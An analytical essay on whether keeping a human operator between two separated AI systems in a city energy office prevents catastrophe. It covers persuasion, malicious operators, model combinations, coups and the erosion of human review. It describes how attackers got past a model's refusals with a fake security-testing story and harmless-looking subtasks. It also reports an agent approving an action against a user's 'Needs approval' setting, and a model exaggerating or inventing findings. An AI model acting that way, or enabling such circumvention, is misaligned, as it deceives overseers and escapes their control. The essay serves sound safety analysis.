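Another difference would make steering easier: a strategic system could work with the same official for years, whereas participants met a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's persuasive advantage may not extend to human persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, since relationships can make messages unusually effective. But after forty good forecasts, the official may know and trust the strategic system too. None of these experiments followed a working relationship of that kind.

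The system could also obtain the working false commands from cycle 6 just by making a request for better defences seem sensible, without ever asking for anything as alarming as a weapon.

The experiments provide little evidence of how often a model would mislead its user without instructions to persuade, because most of the tested models had such instructions. The city wouldn't deliberately give its strategic system a hidden goal, but it does ask the system to recommend options and win public support for them, so the system argues for conclusions as part of its normal work. The experiments make it unsafe to assume that an official is independent of such a system, but they don't show how often a trained official would approve something catastrophic.

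### Shorter, slower and more structured memos

The experiment with coached debaters suggests that the office could make the strategic system less persuasive by limiting how fast and how much it writes. These limits removed about 30% of the AI's effect on opinions, but it was still as persuasive as a coached elite debater. The researchers imposed both limits together, so it's unclear from the experiment which mattered more. For a memo that the official reads the next morning, length probably matters more than speed.

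A limit on the number of messages would probably do less. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, investors could send up to ten messages but most commonly sent one, and a single exchange was often enough.

Shorter messages also carry less useful information. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI, participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 11.8 points, and so did their ratings of its arguments. A 55-word memo about the evening peak would have had no room to mention the patients' group, and the official might never have asked for a list of exempt devices. A tight limit also forces the system to choose which facts to include, so the office would be protected from a flood of claims but more exposed to a misleading selection of true ones.

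Fixed formats look more promising for an office that needs detail. The official could list the options before asking for advice, always including the option of doing nothing. The system would then fill in the same fields for each option, with a source for every figure and a probability for every forecast. This would make a missing district or option easier to spot and would let the office track the accuracy of past forecasts. The consultant study recommends a milder step, asking the model for a neutral, academic style. That may remove flattery, but Gemini's results were similar with and without instructions to manipulate, which suggests that tone is not the main problem. Fixed formats don't solve the problem of trust either, because a good record on forty forecasts could persuade the official not to check the next one.

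The same researchers also recommend separate AI "judges" that criticise another system's answers and raise counterarguments. An independent critic could point out the nine missing districts, which the official might not notice. The forum post on persuasive AI is less confident that this would work, and suggests that someone who watches two capable systems disagree might be unable to decide, or might start trusting one more than the other. The critic would be most useful if it named a fact the official could look up, because the official then wouldn't have to decide which system sounded better.

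Restarting the strategic system before each memo would stop it from learning the official's habits, but would also make its advice somewhat worse. It would not reduce the trust the system has already earned, because the official would still remember its successes.

### Outsiders who pose as colleagues or systems

An outsider could steer the official even if both systems were honest. A caller might claim to be the grid's duty engineer and ask for the names of the four substations, or a forged memo in the strategic system's usual format might request an unusual design. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could help people run scams on a larger scale, because they would no longer need a human for every conversation. They add that login and identity checks limit whom such an AI can reach. The office could have each system's machine digitally sign its files, and the official could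 call colleagues back on a known number before acting on an unusual request. These precautions can establish who sent a message, but a genuine memo from the strategic system would pass them all.

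## What if the operator is the one who intends harm?

Digital signatures and call-backs protect the official from impostors, but nothing described so far would stop an official who wants to harm the city. A human-only link depends heavily on the good-faith condition, which requires an operator who doesn't want to cause serious harm. Under separation, one person has the full combination of strategy and technology that neither AI system has.

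By cycle 8 of the city's project, the official knows enough to plan an attack on the grid, and no restart rule can remove that knowledge. The official can also end the separation at any time by pasting whole memos from one system into the other or connecting the two machines. An operator acting in bad faith can therefore break the no-other-path condition, which the protection against autonomous failure depends on.

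### Requests that fit either motive

If the official wanted to cause a long blackout, they would never have to ask either system for one. People who protect a grid and people who attack it both want to know where it is weakest, so the questions in the ten cycles would serve either purpose. A colleague who read the questions could not tell from the wording whether the official meant to protect the grid or attack it.

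Neither system is well placed to notice that an operator intends harm. An operator might ask the technical system how long certain sites can run without power, but its developers have tried to keep it from learning why anyone might want to hurt the people inside. The strategic system understands motives, but it can't judge what a set of engineering findings would allow someone to do. A general model that handled both parts of the work might recognise the purpose and refuse to help. Limiting what each system knows makes it less dangerous if it has a harmful goal of its own, but also makes it worse at recognising a harmful goal in its operator.

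Restarting the systems makes this problem worse. A system that remembered all ten cycles might notice that somebody was collecting weaknesses, but the restart rule is meant to stop information from leaking between cycles through that memory.

People can also work on part of a project without recognising its purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) discusses Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers. Most of them assumed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the overall goal. Ken Alibek, later the programme's First Deputy Director, described scientists who learned the truth only after they were promoted to an inner circle. If trained biologists with an ordinary knowledge of politics could miss the purpose of their own work, a system that knows little about people would probably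 miss the purpose of its work too.

Alibek defected to the United States in 1992 and talked about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Any large secret project risks being exposed this way, because some of the people in it eventually find out what it is for and may object. A project with two AI systems and one operator has no other person in it who could find out and object.

### Testing systems one at a time

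*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reported that people could misuse combinations of individually safe models far more often than either model alone. In one test, a combination succeeded 43% of the time, against about 3% or less for each model by itself. This was an early result, and the models tested are now old.

A later theoretical paper, *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), explains why tests of single systems can miss this. Its minimal example has three capabilities, A, B and a forbidden C, which anyone with both A and B can reach. One agent has only A and the other has only B, so neither can reach C alone, but together they can. A company that approves its components one by one therefore has no formal guarantee that the whole is safe, however carefully it designs each component. The case for a human-only link relies on the same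 structure, with the plan as A and the technical means as B, so all the protection depends on whoever can combine them.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a short proof that, in general, a regulator cannot draw up a list of approved systems such that a pair is safe exactly when both of its members are on the list. Suppose that strategic system S₁ is safe with technical system T₂, and S₂ is safe with T₁, but S₁ is dangerous with T₁. The two safe pairs would put all four systems on the list, so the list would wrongly count S₁ and T₁ as a safe pair.

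1. S₁ and T₂ are safe together, so both must be on the list.
2. S₂ and T₁ are safe together, so both must be on the list.
3. S₁ and T₁ are now both on the list, although they are dangerous together.

Even if each system had its own certificate, the city would need an assessment of the particular pair it plans to use. The same paper notes that a monitor able to read everything each agent sees would reduce the problem to the single-agent case, but in practice the agents may belong to different parties with their own safety measures. In the energy office, only the official sees everything.

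Researchers and regulators have begun to address combinations of AI models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that evaluations of individual models may understate the risk, and predicts that tests of how models interact will become more important. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, tells developers to consider other software into which they can reasonably foresee someone integrating their model. A developer might foresee integration with a common programming tool, but could hardly foresee that an official in one city would carry its model's answers by hand to a competitor's system.

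*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) says research still concentrates on single systems, even though a group of agents with complementary skills might do together what none can do alone. *Magnet* (2026), which studies how to detect misuse spread over many sessions, tested one family of models at a time and calls for monitoring that doesn't depend on a single provider.

Some users already combine models from different companies. In one case in the September report, the developers of a research platform wrote software that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the affected AI companies and the authorities, but the operator had access again within days. Anthropic discovered the combination by investigating its users. There is little public evidence that AI companies routinely test their models together with other companies' models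 before release.

Anthropic writes that in highly technical fields where the same work can help or harm, nobody can reliably identify a user's intent, so a filter cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm. It draws this conclusion from its biology cases, but the reasoning applies equally well to the energy office. The company now thinks the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Both these programmes and a human-only link rely on judging the person instead of the request, though the link involves only one operator.

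### An espionage campaign with a few human decisions

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

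The AI carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort. Anthropic, in a shorter account, counts "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" for people in each campaign. People chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, and decided which stolen data to keep. In one example from the full report, the AI worked for one to four hours and people reviewed its work in two to ten minutes. In another, the AI worked for two to six hours and the review took five to twenty minutes.

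The attackers told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security company test its defences, and their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude was trained to refuse harmful work and had broad knowledge of both computers and people, but it lacked information about what the tasks were really for. The attackers had to invent a cover story for a general model like Claude, but they might not need one for a technical system with no knowledge of companies or crime.

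The case differs from a human-linked pair because software passed results between copies of the same model, while people approved the main steps. The attackers were closer to an official who presses an approval button than to one who rewrites every specification. An operator who did all the integration by hand could not have run a campaign at that speed. The attackers also had to check the results, because the model often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. The campaign is good evidence that a person can supply a purpose the model doesn't see, but much weaker evidence of how far one person could get with two systems that are really separate.

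Anthropic caught the attackers because their sustained activity eventually triggered its detection systems, and it then spent ten days tracing the operation. It could do this because it received many of the attackers' requests. If the city bought its strategic system from one developer and its technical system from another, each developer would see only the official's requests to its own system.

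By September 2026, Anthropic was finding that in every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, people still set the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. Every critical decision in these operations involved a human, and those humans intended the harm.

### Concentrated power

An operator can gain only so much from a blackout in one city, but the same arrangement in a national government or a leading AI company could give its operator abilities that nobody else has. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy.

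People who wanted to take over a country have usually needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who could stop them if enough refused to help. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into its systems that passes security tests. Or a few insiders could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and persuasion. Two AI systems linked only by a human operator come closest to this third case, because nobody else could combine the abilities of a strong strategic system and a strong technical one.

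A person with superhuman tools in enough narrow fields could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, even if none of the tools were generally intelligent. Some people expect narrow systems to stay fairly safe because usefully combining knowledge from different fields is much harder for an AI than excelling in one. Others doubt this because learning one subject often helps a model with the next. But if AIs do struggle to combine knowledge, the operator becomes more important, because a person can do it for them.

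A malicious operator also has to understand what the two systems' outputs would do when combined, and people are often bad at this. The same difficulty that stops an honest operator from noticing a dangerous plan makes it hard for a malicious one to build a plan that works. The malicious operator still has an advantage, because they can keep trying until a plan succeeds, while anyone guarding against them has to stop every attempt.

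The September report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human software engineers on guided weapons. They ran several copies at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all. The group fired a guided rocket in a field test that apparently failed, and within hours they were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon.

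An operator who is neither greedy nor cruel may still feel a duty to act first, and take risks that would otherwise seem reckless, if they believe a rival country's operator is about to gain a decisive advantage. An assessment of the two systems therefore misses part of the danger if it leaves out their operators and the operators' rivals.

Someone who tries to seize power with AI may lose control of the AI. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argues that such a person would have to trust the AI, because they could not easily use other people to control it at the same time. That would make it very easy for misaligned systems, whose goals differ from those their users intended, to take power themselves. An operator planning a coup would have little reason to keep the strategic and technical systems separate once the separation slowed the plan down. Deliberate misuse could then lead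 to the loss of control over AI that the human link was meant to prevent.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that a human culprit is a familiar problem. Employers can vet and monitor people, the threat of prison deters many of them, and courts can hold them responsible afterwards. Banks, armies and weapons laboratories have long relied on such measures, and nobody knows how to apply most of them to an AI system.

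In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of thinking to AI companies. They ask whether employees who might misuse a powerful model have the means, motive and opportunity, and they want companies to provide evidence on all three so that safety doesn't depend on a single argument. The energy office can't do this easily. The official's job provides the means, because it requires both systems' abilities, and much of the opportunity, because it requires seeing and combining both outputs, so safety depends largely on the official's motive.

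Vetting deals with motive most directly. The office could check the official's background and finances before the appointment and again later. But Delaney and colleagues write that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are particularly hard to catch. They also quote Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it lacked the security needed to defend against sophisticated insiders, and a city energy office is unlikely to do better.

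The number of operators matters as well. If a share *p* of vetted operators would misuse the pair, and *n* people hold such a post, the chance that at least one of them would do so is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one candidate in 1,000 is dangerous and vetting catches four out of five of them. About one appointed operator in 5,000 is then dangerous, which a single city might accept. With 500 such offices, the chance that at least one has a dangerous operator is about 10%. If each office employs ten operators in succession, the chance that at least one of the 5,000 is dangerous rises to 63%. Vetting therefore gives much better protection when there are few such posts than when there are many. One dangerous operator in 5,000 would be tolerable if the worst outcome were a blackout, but not if it were something that spreads after a single release.

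Vetting also becomes less reliable over time. An official who was loyal when vetted may later fall into debt, lose a promotion or receive a threat. By then the official may already know about the four substations from ten cycles of honest work, and the office can't remove that knowledge by cancelling a password when the official leaves.

### Watching and punishing the operator

A human-only link should be easier to monitor than most workplaces, because everything important passes through one official. The office could record every document the official opens and every word typed into either system, then ask an auditor to look for unusual patterns. Delaney and colleagues recommend this kind of logging, along with access limits and tests in which someone plays a malicious insider. The city could hire a tester to act as a dishonest official for a month and see whether anyone notices.

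Logs protect best against crude misuse, such as requests unrelated to the office's work, and protect poorly when harmful requests are also useful. One actor in Anthropic's September report used Claude to find suppliers and draft orders for goods with both military and civilian uses, and each request looked "individually mundane". An auditor of the energy office would face the same problem with cycles 6, 7 and 8, and would have to understand both fields to see what the answers mean together. Anyone who reads the whole log also learns both halves of the dangerous combination, so the city would have to vet that person too. Logs also wouldn't show what the official does at home with remembered facts.

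The threat of punishment should deter most officials, who have careers and families and can be identified by the police. The threat is weaker if the harm can pass for an accident. A malicious official could notice the danger in the nine o'clock text message, say nothing and approve the plan. The record would look exactly like that of an honest mistake, so prosecutors would have to prove that the official had noticed the danger.

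Deterrence also fails for someone who expects protection or victory. The people behind the 2025 espionage campaign lost their accounts, but a government that sponsored them is unlikely to prosecute them. A successful coup would put its leader in charge of the courts. Someone ready to die for a cause may not care about being punished. If the operator is also the head of the organisation, the auditors report to the person they are supposed to watch. Sharing the operator's role among several people would help in some of these cases.

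The law also still requires little. Delaney and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most capable models to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using those models internally, but set no minimum standard for the plan. The EU's code calls for the companies that signed it to protect against insider threats. These rules apply to the companies that build the models, so they don't cover a city energy office that buys two of them.

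A human culprit also needs time to form an intention and prepare, and during those months they may change their mind or a colleague may notice something. This delay is an advantage over a fast AI system, which could act on a harmful goal as soon as it had the means. The advantage is smaller when the preparation is part of the job, as it was in the ten cycles, and it shrinks as AI takes over more of the work. In the espionage campaign, people approved hours of the AI's work in minutes, which leaves little time for second thoughts or for a colleague to become suspicious.

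## Will the human step survive pressure for speed and lower cost?

A careful and loyal official protects the city only while the office keeps them between the two systems. The office could remove the official without meaning any harm, simply because somebody notices that they are the slowest part of the process.

### Gwern's case against supervised tools

The best-known argument that such a role won't last comes from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only answers questions, and people review its answers and act on them, whereas an agent AI acts by itself. Holden Karnofsky, who popularised the idea of tool AI, gave the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. A human-linked pair consists of two such tools. Gwern argues that tools lose to agents because agents are worth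 more money and become more intelligent.

The first reason rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share *p* of a process becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

However large *s* becomes, the overall speedup never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*). Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the program can at most double the firm's speed. The firm would then be at a severe disadvantage against a competitor that has no person involved in each decision.

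Suppose one cycle in the energy office takes 60 minutes. The two systems take 30, and the official spends the other 30 reading, rewriting and deciding. If new models make the AI part ten times faster, the cycle takes 33 minutes. The whole cycle is then only 1.8 times faster, and the official accounts for 91% of the time.

| Time the AI part takes | Cycle with the official | Official's share | Cycle without the official | Speed-up from removing the official |
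|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 50% | 30 minutes | 2 times |
| 3 minutes | 33 minutes | 91% | 3 minutes | 11 times |
| 18 seconds | 30.3 minutes | 99% | 18 seconds | 101 times |

The official works at the same pace in every row, but the office gives up more cycles by keeping them each time the AI systems get faster. With the AI part at three minutes, an eight-hour day has room for 14 cycles with the official and 160 without. Cutting the official's work from 30 minutes to 15 would save more time than any further improvement in the AI. It would shorten the cycle to 18 minutes, while even an infinitely fast AI would leave it at 30. A manager who wants speed will therefore look first at how long the official spends reading.

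Amdahl's law can also be a reason to keep the official. The city wants to test its grid software in one district for six weeks, or about 1,000 hours. Removing half an hour of human work would shorten the project by about 0.05%. A human link adds little to the total time when the slowest step is a trial, construction or a council that meets once a month. The pressure to remove it is strongest when both the work and its results are digital, as in trading, software and computer attacks.

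Gwern's second reason is that an AI that can act should learn more than one that waits for what people give it, because it can choose which data to study, decide how long to work on a hard question and run its own experiments. Gwern adds a proof that an agent can always match a tool's performance, because it can decline to act and only answer. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it doesn't compare the harm each could do.

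Much of this is compatible with a human link, since the technical system can run thousands of simulations on its own machine without contacting the strategic system. But the two systems can't query each other freely. In the first cycle, the official found the 27-megawatt compromise by carrying a few messages between them. Directly connected systems could try every combination of payments, evenings and households, and might find one that needs no third evening. Keeping the official may therefore leave the city with a worse plan, as well as delay it.

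### What happened to human and computer chess teams

In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team. According to Gwern's history, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the human players, often not grandmasters, left most of the play to the program and chose among the moves it suggested. Around 2007, teams increasingly won because the human on the other side made a mistake their program could exploit, such as clicking on the wrong square. The human contribution then shrank mostly to preparing openings before the game.

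The middle stage of the chess history looks a lot like the official's job, and it ended within a few years. Its end fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that adding a person usually lowers performance when the AI is better at the task than the person. But a chess team keeps its human only to win more games. Because a bad move can't cause a disaster such as a city-wide blackout, the team loses nothing by dropping a person who no longer helps it win. The history is therefore good evidence about organisations that judge the operator by average results, but weaker evidence about those that would accept somewhat worse results to prevent a disaster.

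Gwern thinks the same pressures operate in war, where lives are at stake. The essay describes an American drone programme that struggled to hire and keep enough pilots, with signs that operational pressure was turning the people who remained into rubber stamps. It also concedes that law and the fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing together may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

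### Human leaders with specialised AI

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman are more optimistic about people. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, they imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other consisting entirely of AI. They doubt that the second firm would have a large advantage.

They distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge that somebody can evaluate when it is finished, from long-term goals, such as raising a company's value over ten years. AI should excel at the first kind. They expect diminishing returns to intelligence for the second, because the world becomes unpredictable beyond a certain point. Elaborate weather models beat simple ones a few days ahead, but the advantage fades over longer periods.

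They also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, companies would recruit their leaders from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. This is suggestive, but the data cover only the human range, so they are weak evidence about a system that could read every complaint the city has ever received.

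If Barak and Edelman are right, a city that leaves its large decisions to a person doesn't fall far behind. That would protect the official's strategic decisions, such as choosing the 30-megawatt target or deciding whether a third evening is worth seven megawatts, but not the job of carrying information between systems. Their argument is about who sets strategy, and they are happy for short-term AI to drive cars and execute trades unaided. Their human chief executive could connect the AI engineers to the AI advisers and read a monthly report, which would leave the firm with a human leader but nobody carrying information between its systems.

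Barak and Edelman's argument also makes the strategic system less worth having. If superhuman intelligence adds little to long-term planning, the city could let its officials plan and buy only the technical system, avoiding the risk of a persuasive adviser. If it adds a lot, the human chief executive is at the disadvantage they doubt exists. Linking the two systems through a person is most attractive between these extremes, when the strategic system gives useful advice but a person can still judge it well enough to compete.

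Barak and Edelman's reply is weakest on speed. They compare the quality of long-term decisions but hardly discuss how fast a leader makes them. In a market that changes every hour, an AI executive no wiser than a human one could still win by deciding faster. A commenter adds that showing that most elaborate strategies fail is not enough, because an AI would need to find only one that works. Barak and Edelman were also sceptical about AI persuasion, comparing it to talking a dog out of a bone, but later experiments with coached debaters and bank chatbots make that comparison hard to defend. They agree with Gwern about chess. Human-and-program teams consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since the program AlphaZero, presumably because the human had become unnecessary.

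### How programmers stopped approving each step

Software development is the best place to see what people do with a human step they are free to remove. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people used its coding agent Claude Code, which at the time asked for permission before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

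The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, although the typical stretch still lasted about 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' growing trust contributed to it. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

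More experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that the experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong. It therefore advises governments not to require a person to approve every action, a rule it expects would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the advice is reasonable for ordinary programming, where a user can usually undo a bad change.

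It suits the energy office less well. An official who watches two connected systems and interrupts them when something looks wrong may act only after the names of the four substations have reached the strategic system. The office could then restart that system, but this would help only if somebody noticed before the system used the names. Anthropic also cautions that software is unusually easy to test, and that the shift may be slower where checking work takes as much expertise as producing it.

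The study shows who approved automatically but not why. People who found the agent unreliable may have quit before their 750th session, leaving users who trust it more than the average beginner ever would. Part of the change may also come from users adjusting a cautious default to suit themselves.

### The default changes

Anthropic replaced the cautious default within the year. *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the automated check on commands as an optional preview, explaining that the old setting was safe but didn't let users start a large task and walk away. At that stage, Anthropic still recommended using auto mode only in isolated environments. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

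By then many users had already removed themselves from the approval step, though most organisations would have described them all as supervising their agents. Users were approving 97% of the permission prompts they saw, and 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the checks. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking. Most of these rules allowed any program in a common programming language, which in practice means almost anything.

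Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code contributions. Keen programmers may be more productive and quicker to adopt a new mode, so the mode probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Even so, a manager who sees that figure has a strong reason to stop requiring approvals.

### Removal to save money and removal to improve safety

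Anthropic said it made the change because auto mode saves time and, in the experiment with 1,053 testers, caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Real use showed a similar difference. Among sessions that an automatic safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Flagged sessions aren't typical, and an AI model graded the harm, but the difference held at every severity level.

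The two reasons have different consequences, and an office can tell which one applies by imagining an official who works for free and answers instantly. If it would still remove this official, the reason is performance. Chess teams would still remove the human, because even a free and instant partner would choose worse moves than the program. A trading firm might keep the human, because its main complaint is the delay. The programmers who skipped all checks didn't replace their own approval with anything, so they were clearly saving time.

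An organisation that removes a person to save time faces the same dangers with one fewer check. A rule requiring a human check could prevent this, and if it bound every competitor, none would fall behind by obeying it. When the automated check is better, the same rule might cause harm by keeping the worse reviewer. Using both could then be best, though in Anthropic's experiment people caught very little that auto mode had missed.

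This comparison is incomplete for a human-linked pair, because the official also keeps the two systems separate. When a program checks commands for a single agent, it replaces only the person's judgement. But if a program checks what passes between the strategic and technical systems and forwards whatever it approves, it also removes the separation, because either system could try to influence the other through it. The program might still recognise a dangerous combination better than the official would. But the city would then be relying on the quality of one more AI, and the claim that no catastrophe happens without a human choice would no longer apply.

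### Loosening human review in stages

Regulators could also plan the removal of the human step in advance. For example, a state might let an AI prescribe acne treatments from a short list of skin creams without a doctor's visit. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the next 400 patients' prescriptions after they are issued, and then check a weekly sample.

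From the 101st patient on, the physician can discover a bad prescription but can no longer prevent it. This is probably acceptable for a mild skin cream, because the patient can stop using it. The stages also give the state a record to review before each step, which the programmers who turned off their prompts didn't have.

If the physicians found no serious error in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The upper limit after *n* cases without an error is roughly 3/*n*, so after 500 cases it would be about 0.6%. An energy office that followed the same schedule would know after 500 cycles that disasters were rarer than about one in 170. That guarantee would be useless if a single disaster could disable the grid, yet 500 cycles without an incident would look like an excellent reason to stop reviewing them. To rule out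 a rate above one in 10,000, the office would need about 30,000 cycles without a disaster, which would take more than eight years at ten cycles a day.

### Google DeepMind's programmers

Google DeepMind's experience suggests that removing the human step can be slow even at a company with strong reasons to hurry. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, summarises the company's October 2026 report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The share that people handed over completely rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. If it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would reach half of all changes in about three and a half years, although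 such growth is seldom linear.

People kept two roles there, contributing to changes and reviewing them, and the reviewing role looks more durable. They contributed to 88% of changes largely because the AI couldn't yet manage alone. Argon solved only about half the problems in an internal test, and staff still chose research directions, designed experiments and worked out why training runs had gone wrong. This role should shrink as the models improve. A person also reviewed every change before release, including the 11.9%, because the company chose to require it. The company can keep or reverse that decision however capable the models become.

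Such a decision causes longer delays as AI writes more code, because more of it waits for a reviewer. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, calls reviewing the next bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts. Google's chief executive had already said in April that engineers now supervise autonomous teams of agents, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026).

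DeepMind's October report found no meaningful acceleration of its AI research as a whole, a conclusion based partly on a survey of 12 senior staff. But six weeks later, Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu credited the company's faster progress to AI that helps develop its successors, while insisting that human oversight would remain essential. The change seems to be larger at Anthropic. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, probably mainly because AI does some of the research. A rival advancing that fast gives DeepMind a reason to reconsider how much human review to keep.

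### An official who stays but does less

The energy office would be more likely to remove the human step through a series of sensible improvements to the official's 30-minute task than by eliminating the job, which would be easier to notice. Suppose the official spends 12 minutes reading the memo, 10 writing the specification, and 8 checking and rewriting the technical system's answer.

| Change in the office | Official's time | Whole cycle, with the AI part at 3 minutes |
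|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | 33 minutes |
| The official reads an AI summary of the memo | 21 minutes | 24 minutes |
| An AI also drafts the specification | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| An AI also rewrites the technical system's answer | 7 minutes | 10 minutes |

With these invented figures, the changes save the office 23 of the 30 minutes it could save by dismissing the official. The official keeps the same job title and still signs everything, but after the first change no longer sees what the summary leaves out. After the second, an AI decides which facts about residents the technical system receives, unless the official catches and removes them. By the end, the official is mostly approving messages that software has written in both directions.

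The official may well welcome each step, because summaries are pleasant to read and drafting specifications is tedious. But if the strategic system writes the drafts, it also gains a direct way to communicate with the technical system, because the official only edits its words.

Product design can speed this up. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it consults its user. In one test, the agent inferred from a user's 95% approval rate that the user preferred fewer check-ins, and it stopped presenting low-risk plans for approval before starting work. Changes to security-sensitive files still needed permission. This is helpful to a programmer, but in the energy office a 95% approval rate could mean either that the systems are reliable or that the official has stopped reading, and an agent designed this way would respond the same way to both. The design also depends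 on the agent recognising which material is low-risk. The specification in cycle 8, about the order in which crews restored power after a storm, would probably have been treated as low-risk.

A person may even lose the role without being told. In May and June 2026, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that Claude sometimes let an AI reviewer approve an action although the user had selected "Needs approval". In the documented example, Claude created an email draft without asking. An unsent draft harms nobody, but the user couldn't tell from the setting that it didn't cover every action. An energy office would need to check its logs as well as its settings to be sure that every message still went through the official.

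### Liability, professional rules and Article 14

All this makes the loss of the human step look likely, but people can decide against it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately and needn't treat it as an inevitable result of greater capability. Anthropic's customers have that choice, since an administrator can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. The energy office is also under less pressure than a trading firm, because no other office is competing to run the same grid. A determined manager can resist budget pressure and impatient colleagues for longer than they could resist competition from a rival eleven times faster.

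Liability helps keep people in place. If a plan blacks out a hospital, the city will want to show that a qualified person examined it, and its insurer may insist on that. Professional rules have a similar effect. Doctors need a licence to prescribe, and in many places a licensed engineer has to sign the designs for public works. But signing takes seconds, so a city that worries mainly about blame can keep the official for the signature and let software do the other 29 minutes of work. Liability and professional rules therefore protect the official's job more than the reading and rewriting that make it useful.

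The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring the work itself. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

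Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article also does not prohibit connecting two AI systems directly. An office could satisfy it with a trained supervisor, a clear display and a stop button, without having a person relay information between the systems.

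The duty will also take effect later than planned. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

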